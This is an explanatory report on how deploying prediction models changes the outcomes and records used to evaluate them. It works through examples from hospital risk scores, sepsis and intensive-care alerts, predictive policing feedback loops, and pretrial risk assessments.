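A rise in AUC can therefore accompany either harm or benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, a hospital can tell which from the change in AUC if it also knows whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one.

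| Predicted outcome | Treated before | Treated now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Those with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Those with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

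The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Treatment has not changed for patients with good forecasts, so a wider gap must mean the other patients are doing worse. The last row covers many prevention programmes, in which a model loses accuracy because treatment succeeds. In the opening section's example, one group had a 40% risk of illness and another had 10%. A programme that halves the first group's risk reduces the AUC from 0.70 to about 0.60.

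The table is reliable only in the setting for which van Amsterdam and colleagues proved it. They leave more than two risk groups to future work, and with three groups the table can give the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone in three groups of 100 used to get a treatment, and that 90, 85 and 50 of them survived. Doctors now treat only the first group. Survival in the second group falls to 50 and in the third to 45, so 40 more people die and nobody does better. The AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.71, because survival in the second group is now almost as low as in the third, and ranking one above the other does little to separate those who survive from those who die. The first row of the table would wrongly classify this change as a benefit.

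Many medical scores have dozens of possible values, and past treatment usually varied from patient to patient, as it did for people with asthma. In such cases, a change in AUC is a weak guide to harm. This matters for regulation because van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance.

### A model that stays calibrated

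Calibration is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on old records and remains so after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then the new policy has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only in groups where treatment has no effect on the outcome.

If the model is calibrated on old records, its forecast for each group equals that group's outcome under the old policy. If it is still calibrated after the policy changes, the same forecast equals the outcome under the new policy, so the two outcomes must be equal. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 50% survival for the fast group, but 25% survive under the new policy, so the model is no longer calibrated. It could have stayed calibrated only if half of those patients also survived without radiotherapy.

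A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, even in the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, although they conclude that it is not. If radiotherapy had made no difference to survival in the fast group, withdrawing it would have spared 100 patients the side effects without causing any deaths. The centre wanted that result, and the model would have stayed calibrated. The proof shows only that the predicted outcome did not change, and a treatment can matter for other reasons.

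Part of the result also holds in much more general settings. The overall survival rate equals the average forecast for any calibrated model, with any number of risk groups and any pattern of past treatment. If the mix of patients stays the same after doctors start using the model, so does the average forecast. Therefore, if the model is still perfectly calibrated, using it cannot have changed the overall survival rate.

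Survival may still have changed for some of the patients. Suppose the 100 patients with fast tumours include 50 fit people and 50 frail people, and the model does not distinguish them. With radiotherapy, 35 of the fit patients and 15 of the frail ones survive. Without it, 25 of each survive. A forecast of 50% is correct in both cases, although without radiotherapy ten more fit patients die and ten more frail patients live. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that harm to subgroups the model does not distinguish needs more study.

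Calibration is also never exact in practice. If 100 patients each have a 50% chance of survival, usually between 40 and 60 will survive. A policy that saved or killed five patients in a group of that size could easily go unnoticed. Other changes can also hide an effect, such as a better drug arriving in the same year as a harmful policy.

When calibration does fail, the direction of the error can warn of harm. In both the radiotherapy example and the example with three groups, survival fell well below the forecast in the groups that lost treatment. This shortfall is a better warning than the AUC, which rose in one example and fell in the other. It doesn't prove that losing treatment caused the harm, because survival can also fall if sicker patients arrive or other care gets worse.

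Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving randomly chosen doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best test but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Cooper and colleagues had proposed much the same trial for pneumonia in 1997. They considered it unethical to send patients home at random, because some would be too ill, and suggested assigning the decision aid to doctors at random instead. The aid would be useful if those doctors' patients did at least as well as other patients and more of them stayed at home.

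## Intensive-care alerts: a warning that works makes the model look worse

In the radiotherapy example, the model's ranking looked better because doctors withheld treatment and patients died. Hospital alerts can instead make a model look worse when they work. A computer recalculates each patient's risk of, say, organ failure from the medical records, and sends an alarm when the risk passes a threshold so that staff can act in time. If staff prevent the organ failure, the records show an alarm followed by no organ failure, just as they would for a false alarm.

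Such an alarm is a self-defeating prediction, like the 40% forecast in the opening section. Balcarcel and colleagues call the model behind it a "victim of its own success".

### How treatment turns correct alarms into false ones

Suppose a model sends alarms for 200 of 1,000 patients. If nobody responded, 100 of the 200 would deteriorate, as would 25 of the other 800. Half the alarms would be false, and the model's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients for whom it sends an alarm, would be 80% (100 of 125). Now suppose staff respond to some of the alarms, chosen at random, and treatment works for some of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

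| Alarms that staff respond to | Deteriorations that treatment prevents | Patients who deteriorate | Alarms that look false | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125 | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 85 | 70% | 71% |
| 90% | 50% | 80 | 72.5% | 69% |
| 90% | 80% | 53 | 86% | 53% |

The model is the same in every row, yet in the last row only one alarm in seven looks correct, even though 72 fewer patients deteriorate than in the first. The share of alarms that look false is 1 − p(1 − r·e), where p is the share that would be correct without a response, r is the share that staff respond to, and e is the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents. A better treatment therefore lowers the measured accuracy more when staff respond more often.

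Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced this effect with a published hospital model. They changed some real records as if doctors had treated more of the patients with alarms and saved some of those patients. The model's AUC dropped sharply as the response rate and the treatment's effectiveness approached 100%. In a separate simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made the measured sensitivity about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alarms about 65% too low.

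The figures for patients without an alarm remain reliable as long as the model doesn't change their care. Their care is the same in every row of the table, so 25 of these 800 patients deteriorate each time. If nurses checked them less often because no alarm had sounded, more than 25 might deteriorate.

Ansari and colleagues also propose a correction, which adds the deteriorations that treatment prevented back into the share of correct alarms. In the last row, 14% of alarms look correct and treatment prevented 72 deteriorations among 200 patients, so the corrected share is 14% + 72/200 = 50%, the true figure. The 72 is hard to estimate. A hospital has to know how many extra patients got treatment because of the model and how much the treatment helped them, even though doctors didn't choose whom to treat at random. The method also requires a single prediction per patient, but many intensive-care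 models update their predictions every few minutes.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff usually follow it and the model's accuracy seems to fall, the alerts may be working. This is only a clue, because staff who follow a bad model's advice will also see many alarms for patients who don't deteriorate.

Few hospitals would have the records to tell the difference. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose a formal test of whether a model's performance drops by more than a set margin after deployment. In the example, the test would correctly detect a large drop in measured performance, but a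 hospital that switched the model off in response would lose an alert that prevents 72 deteriorations per thousand patients.

### When engineers retrain the model

So far only the measurement has gone wrong, but retraining can damage the model itself. As with the prevention programme in the opening section, a model fitted to the last row of the table would give the patients with alarms a risk of only 14%, which might be too low to trigger an alarm.

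Akhil Vaid and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023, using records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The team simulated what would happen if doctors acted on the predictions, varying how often they did so and how well treatment worked. They set each alarm threshold to catch 90% of cases and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome who get no alarm.

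ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports results for three scenarios. In the first, engineers retrained a mortality model once after doctors had used it, and it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. The new data included patients who had dangerous symptoms but survived because they were treated. This made the retrained model worse at identifying patients in danger, so catching the same share of deaths meant more unnecessary alarms.

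In the second scenario, the hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and then built a new one to predict mortality. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing a complication can prevent a death that would have followed it. Treatment prompted by the first model therefore changed the data used to build the second, even though no doctor had yet used a mortality model.

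In the third scenario, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If doctors act on a kidney warning, the patient's risk of death may fall, which would make that morning's mortality forecast out of date. New predictions from fresh data would help, but collecting the data can be expensive or impractical.

The ranges are wide because the simulation used different assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance which assumptions will hold. The simulation shows only how large the damage could be, because no doctor actually acted on these predictions. Vaid's team found no updating method that worked in every case, and urged hospitals to track the patients whose care a prediction had influenced.

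Later work supports the warning about retraining but narrows it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study in which repeated updates could increase false alarms even while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than retraining on recent data alone, probably because the older records dilute those that the model has affected. The study used a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess, so it is not an independent test at a new hospital. The review also describes simulations in which retrained models outperformed unchanged ones. Retraining can help when the patients themselves have changed, but it does harm when successful treatment has changed the data.

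### Alarms and the next blood test

Tracking a model's influence requires a record of each prediction and what staff did next. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) designed MedLog, a standard format for such records. They tried it on BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns intensive-care doctors of circulatory or respiratory failure. Over about three months, the trial produced 223,840 records for 212 admissions, one every five minutes for each patient.

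One of BEACON's inputs is the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when organs get too little oxygen. 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours of a circulatory alarm, compared with 60% in alarm-free periods drawn at random from the same patients' stays. After adjusting for the time since the last test, Noori and colleagues estimated that patients got their next test at 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

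If the alarms prompted the extra tests, they changed BEACON's later inputs. But Noori and colleagues point out that a doctor may notice a patient getting worse at the same moment the alarm goes off, and would then have ordered the test anyway.

A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia provides stronger evidence that alerts change testing. SCREEN, described by Critical Care Reviews, ran the same sepsis alert on every ward but at first showed it to staff on only some. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.2% of patients had a lactate test on wards where staff could see it, compared with 10.3% where they could not. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) gives an adjusted increase of 30%. The alert in SCREEN was a simple rule, not BEACON, but doctors in Bern probably act on alarms too.

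A test can affect BEACON's risk score even when the result is normal, because the model also responds to how recent the test is. Noori and colleagues looked at records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure. The average risk score was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, although these patients were also about to deteriorate. Like the sepsis models that relied on doctors' lactate orders, BEACON had learned from doctors' behaviour, in this case that a long gap between tests usually means the patient is stable.

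A falling score can therefore mean that the data are getting old rather than that the patient is recovering. A doctor who finds the low score reassuring may put off the next test, which would lower the score further. The two averages come from partly different patients, and those with old results may have looked healthier at first. Even so, a score of 0.01 was far too low for people within hours of circulatory failure.

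BEACON's developers had checked for this problem before the model was in use and reported only a minor effect. Their check left out times when lactate or blood-pressure readings were missing, which is when old data do the most damage. The problem became visible only once the hospital had a record of every prediction.

Extra testing can also affect the recorded outcome. BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a high lactate level, so a test prompted by an alarm may reveal a failure that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. This would make more alarms look correct, which could offset the alarms that look false because treatment succeeded and keep the false-alarm rate steady even when both effects are present.

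The log also led the hospital to stop sending alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already at the bedside. Doctors had complained about these early alarms, which made up 16.5% of the total and were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated.

### Do sepsis alerts prevent deaths?

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The results of the individual studies are less clear than the combined result.

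*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses to possible sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. The study compared the 705 days before launch with the 145 days after, covering 6,217 patients. After launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died, compared with the 11.4% expected from a statistical forecast based on the earlier period. The estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved. Patients also received the full set of recommended treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

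But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, only 0.8 points higher than afterwards. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible because the later period ran from December to April, but there was no department without COMPOSER to compare against over the same months. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

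An alert could also lower the death rate by changing who counts as a sepsis patient. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients were milder cases that staff used to miss, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no one. Winter infections could also explain the increase. The patients' severity scores were almost identical in the two periods, which suggests that milder cases are not the main explanation.

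Another system, TREWS, monitored over 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Prompt action may not account for all of this difference, because staff may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

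SCREEN had a stronger design. Its 60,055 patients were on wards that switched to visible alerts in a random order between 2019 and 2021. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts and 3.1% of those without had died in hospital. After adjustment for the period and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (7% to 23%). Some adjustment was clearly necessary, since more wards had visible alerts later in the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the group without. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on that adjustment being correct. Patients in the alert group also had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads when antibiotics kill its competitors, and more of them started dialysis or similar treatment.

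Other trials have found little or no effect on patients. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. With alerts, 39.0% of children received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% without. There was no clear difference in how many went into shock, but with 1,331 visits the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* randomised 1,377 patients and found that paging doctors raised the share who received recommended care from 17.1% to 22.7%, but 8.4% of patients died with the pages and 8.3% without. That trial was also small for detecting a difference in deaths.

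Results also vary between hospitals. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, February 2026) reported that deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four English hospital groups studied after digital screening began. After adjustment for existing trends and changes in the patients, the fall was statistically significant at only one. Alerts seemed to work better on general wards than in intensive care, and better where an emergency team was available day and night.

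In a 2026 study by Nahass and colleagues, alerts went straight to a rapid response team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports more call-outs and fewer deaths. Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026) puts the reduction in deaths at 18% in what appears to be the same study. The finding is an association, so other changes in care could account for part of it.

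### A weak model that helped, and an accurate one that changed little

The early Epic sepsis model from the previous section also did badly in an outside test in Michigan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

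Successful treatment is unlikely to explain such poor results. In the table's example, treatment would have to prevent about 88% of the deteriorations among patients with alarms to lower the measured sensitivity from 80% to 33%. No sepsis trial described here found an effect nearly that large.

Yet a randomised test of Epic's score at one American hospital found a benefit. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that staff saw a warning in the records and a pharmacist received an automatic message. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median time alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1 of the first 28 days.

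The review also covers a trial in Thailand of a far more accurate model, with an AUC of 0.93. Using it raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai department was already fast, so even a perfect alert could have saved little time. The American hospital had more time to save, and the message to the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score.

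An alert helps when it gives staff information they did not already have and they have a treatment that works. Accuracy measures neither of these conditions. The number of deaths is also not enough on its own to judge a model. If deaths do not fall, the model may be poor, but staff may also be ignoring it or have no effective treatment to give.

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy by keeping its alerts from the staff who treat the patients. Noori and colleagues did this in a small study of tetanus in Vietnam, where alerts went to a doctor who was not involved in the patients' care. An alert that was not followed by deterioration was then much more likely to be a real mistake. Measuring benefit requires staff to see the alerts for some patients and not for others, and most research stops before that stage. Of the 11 machine-learning studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems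 for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to patients or their care.

BEACON's log came from a randomised trial of this kind, in which two parts of the Bern intensive-care unit alternate between periods with and without its alerts. The trial compares deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure, so it can show whether patients benefit even if the alerts make it impossible to measure BEACON's accuracy from the records.

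## Predictive policing: patrols that change the record of crime

If a police department sends patrols where a model forecasts crime, the officers may discover offences that nobody would have reported, and those offences become data for the next forecast. Alarms in intensive care can affect records in a similar way. Patients in Bern got their next blood test sooner after an alarm, and an extra test can reveal an organ failure that would otherwise go unrecorded.

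An offence enters police records only if an officer discovers it or somebody reports it. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences, and the police record 20 in the first, which they patrol heavily, and 5 in the second. A model fitted to these records will forecast four times as much crime in the first district. If patrols stay the same, next year's records will match the forecast, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac write that software of this kind "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

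### From records to patrol boxes

Police have long mapped "hot spots" where their records show the most crime. PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, became the most widely used predictive version in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square, calculates a risk for each box before every shift, and gives officers a map of the riskiest ones. Its only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

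The formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the box's long-run background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase then decays at a speed set by ω. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a box with a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day rises to 0.07 just after a burglary and drops back to 0.06 a week later.

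*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to borrowing this formula. Seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers are only in some places, and the software influences which ones.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. In 2010, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. To estimate where drug users lived, they combined a 2011 national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's census figures. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city.

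They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

In this first run, patrols had no effect on the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and used the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecast rate for targeted boxes then exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime but doesn't estimate how much more they find.

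PredPol replied that it avoids forecasting drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Other critics pointed out that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered both objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human-rights research group behind the study. Lum argued that home addresses are a reasonable guide, since about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and most drug use happens indoors. That is plausible but hard to check, because the police may mostly catch people who use or carry drugs in the street. Lum's stronger answer is that the second run doesn't depend on the survey, because even a representative set of records becomes unrepresentative once patrols add to it in some places and not in others.

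### Why an early lead lasts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), by Ensign and colleagues, explains the loop with a mathematical model called a Pólya urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for the north of a city and black for the south. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the day's patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

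Suppose the north starts with 30 records and the south with 10, although a patrol has the same 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district. On average, the records grow like this:

| Patrols so far | Records in the north | Records in the south | Gap | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| 400 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 75% |
| 4,000 | 330 | 110 | 220 | 75% |

The gap in recorded crimes between the north and the south keeps growing, and the north's share does not tend to return to 50%. The south produces a quarter of the new records because it gets a quarter of the patrols, so the new data always seem to confirm the old split.

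Chance also affects the final split of patrols. In any single run, the north's share fluctuates at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up. If the north starts with 30 records and the other district with 10, the north usually ends up with between 60% and 87% of the patrols. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely, so two districts with equal crime and equal records can end up with very different numbers of patrols.

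Suppose the crime rates differ, so that a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in the north and a 10% chance in the south. A split in proportion to crime would give the north about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets practically all of them. Each recorded crime brings the same number of patrols to either area, but patrols in the north discover 10% more crime, so the north's records always grow at a faster rate.

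With rates this close, though, the north's share grows very slowly. If both districts start with 10 records and we ignore chance, the north needs roughly 290,000 patrols to reach a two-thirds share. With discovery rates of 20% and 10%, it reaches 90% after about 4,800 patrols, while a split proportional to those rates would give it 67%.

Software that picks the highest-ranked places, as PredPol does, can make a lead permanent much sooner than a random draw would. If the department always patrolled the district with more records, and only patrols added records, a northern district that started with 11 records to the other's 10 would get every patrol from the first day.

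### Giving less weight to what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues' correction gives a discovery less weight the more likely the model was to send a patrol to that place. In the first example, the north gets 75% of the patrols, so the department would add a discovery there to the data with a probability of 25%, and one in the south with a probability of 75%. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball and adding the new ball only if the two drawn balls have different colours.

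In 400 patrols, officers discover 30 crimes in the north and 10 in the south, and the department adds an average of 7.5 from each area to its record. These equal additions lower the north's share of recorded crime from 75% to 68%, and eventually to 50%. If the discovery rates are 11% in the north and 10% in the south, the north's share settles at 52%, in proportion to those rates.

The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could apply it to a commercial product without seeing the code. The department would have to know which discoveries came from patrols the model had sent, and how likely the model was to send each one. It would also have to patrol every district at least occasionally, because if the south gets no patrols, there are no discoveries there to give extra weight to.

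Even then, the corrected share reflects how often patrols discover crime, which can differ from how often people commit it. If officers search more people in the north, they will discover more crime there, and the correction will count this as a real difference in crime.

### Crimes that victims report

Most systems in use forecast crimes such as burglary and robbery, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the example with rates of 11% and 10%, if residents also report a crime on 1.1% of days in the north and 1% in the south, and there is one patrol a day, the north's share of patrols settles at about 63% instead of 100%. If reports are ten times as common, it settles at 54%, close to the proportional figure.

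But some residents report less than others, perhaps because they distrust the police. If two districts have equal crime and people in the north report twice as much of it, the north's share settles at two-thirds, however many crimes the patrols discover. Down-weighting the patrols' discoveries would help only partly. Discoveries would then add equally to both districts' records, which would pull the north's share towards 50%, but the uneven reports would keep it above that. With one patrol a day, a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district, and reports on 2% of days in the north and 1% in the south, the north's share would settle at about 56%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Akpinar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated crime in Bogotá. Districts where victims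 reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had, so people there would lose protection rather than face too many patrols.

SoundThinking, the company that took over PredPol's clients, has adopted part of this reasoning. According to its *ResourceRouter Fact Sheet*, its product ResourceRouter uses only crimes that the public typically calls in, and leaves out drug use and traffic stops to avoid feedback. The fact sheet also lists vandalism as excluded, but the company's *Crime Modeling Policy* allows it as an exception. The company also limits how often it sends patrols to the same location, according to its *ResourceRouter FAQs*. This prevents every patrol from going to one place, but it doesn't correct for uneven reporting.

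### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers got a map of twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The maps came at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. Mohler, Short and colleagues reported the results, along with those of a similar trial in Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). With an average amount of patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

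*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were also similar, or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm had chosen the boxes, which the researchers attribute to more crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. This ratio is an imperfect check, because patrols that discover crimes add to both the arrests and the recorded crimes.

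The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not change the ethnic mix of arrests compared with the analysts' maps. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, notes that PredPol's founders conducted the study and argued that the software was no worse than people. The algorithm and the analysts could have been biased in the same way, since they had the same police records. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether arrests were biased to begin with.

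The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop. The type of map changed at random from day to day, so a crime that officers discovered on an algorithm day was in the records when an analyst drew the next map. To test for a loop, a department would have to use the two methods in different districts for months and keep their data separate.

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps by simulating each separately for 300 days in Baltimore. In the simulation, one officer in a neighbourhood detects half of the crimes there, two detect 75%, and the detected crimes are added to the next day's data. Both methods produced feedback loops. Patrols directed by PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in five.

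Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. But in five scenarios, one of their measures, the gap in average patrols between Black and White neighbourhoods, changed fastest with hot-spot maps based on the past month's crimes. In some cases the extra patrols went to mostly White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. Because the simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, it can measure how each method changes the distribution of patrols but not any bias already in the records.

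### When patrols prevent crime

None of these simulations allows for deterrence. Suppose two districts would each have 10 burglaries a week without patrols, and a week of patrols prevents 3. After a week of patrols in the north, the records show 7 burglaries there and 10 in the south. A model that follows the latest records sends the patrols south, then north again a week later. Patrols therefore tend to move around if they prevent crime and to stay where they are if they mainly discover it.

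Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found evidence of both effects in an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019 the department added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its daytime maps. Officers started receiving the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. This let Jabri compare boxes officers saw with boxes the same rule had picked but officers no longer saw, adjusting for each box's crime history.

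Putting a box on the officers' maps reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per thousand boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Crime did not rise in the surrounding boxes. Recorded traffic incidents, which usually come to light only when an officer is present, seemed to increase, but this result was marginally significant. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimates measure the effect of a box being on the map, not the effect of a given amount of patrolling.

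The benefits and burdens differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the targeted boxes, while arrests of Black people for these crimes hardly changed. Traffic arrests increased disproportionately for Black people. These findings need not conflict with those from Los Angeles, where officers had a map of boxes every day and only the method of choosing them varied. Jabri measured the effect of putting a box on the map at all, which either an algorithm or an analyst could produce.

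Deterrence also makes forecasts harder to check, just as successful treatment made correct hospital alarms look false. R Street describes a 2023 analysis that found that about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched a reported crime. If patrols prevent about 30% of crimes, as in Jabri's study, deterrence cannot explain such a poor record. But matches are rare for any forecast about a small box and a single shift. The boxes mapped in Jabri's study averaged only 9.3 serious crimes per thousand boxes, so at least 99% had none. A fairer test would compare crime in the chosen boxes with crime in the boxes the software did not choose.

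### Use, audits and legal limits

The Markup obtained millions of PredPol's predictions for 38 cities and counties and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Unlike the Oakland study, this audit covered real forecasts, but it could not show how much of the pattern came from differences in crime, from uneven records, or from the software's own effect on those records.

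There is also little evidence that the forecasts reduce crime. A randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasts and found only six that met its highest standard of evidence. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. The same year, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

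Police forces still use forecasts, often as part of a larger product. SoundThinking reports that adoption of ResourceRouter has more than doubled. In Britain, SPRITE+'s *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hot spots among current police uses and trials of AI, and Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* announced public meetings about such tools for autumn 2026.

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and legal scholars have warned that officers may treat a computer's forecast as grounds for a stop. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) questioned how constitutional limits on searches apply to these systems. If a forecast leads to more stops in a place, more offences can be recorded there.

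Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. Chicago used such a system until 2019, a "heat list" of people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The research organisation RAND found that people on an early version were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The list drew on arrest records, so being on it could help keep someone there. The European ban does not cover forecasts about places, which can also draw on records they helped to create.

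## Pretrial risk scores: detention whose later effects the score leaves out

American courts also use forecasts about individuals. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home until the case ends. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a risk score. The score estimates what someone will do if released, but not how jail would affect them.

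### What the score predicts

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a widely used score. Its developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reports in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that researchers analyzed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. They picked the nine factors that best predicted how people behave if released before trial.

APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists the three outcomes the PSA predicts: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The first two get a score from 1 to 6, and the third gets a yes-or-no flag. The predictions are based on the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, other pending charges, and past convictions, missed hearings and sentences to incarceration. They cover only the time on pretrial release, so an offence after the case ends has no bearing on whether they were right.

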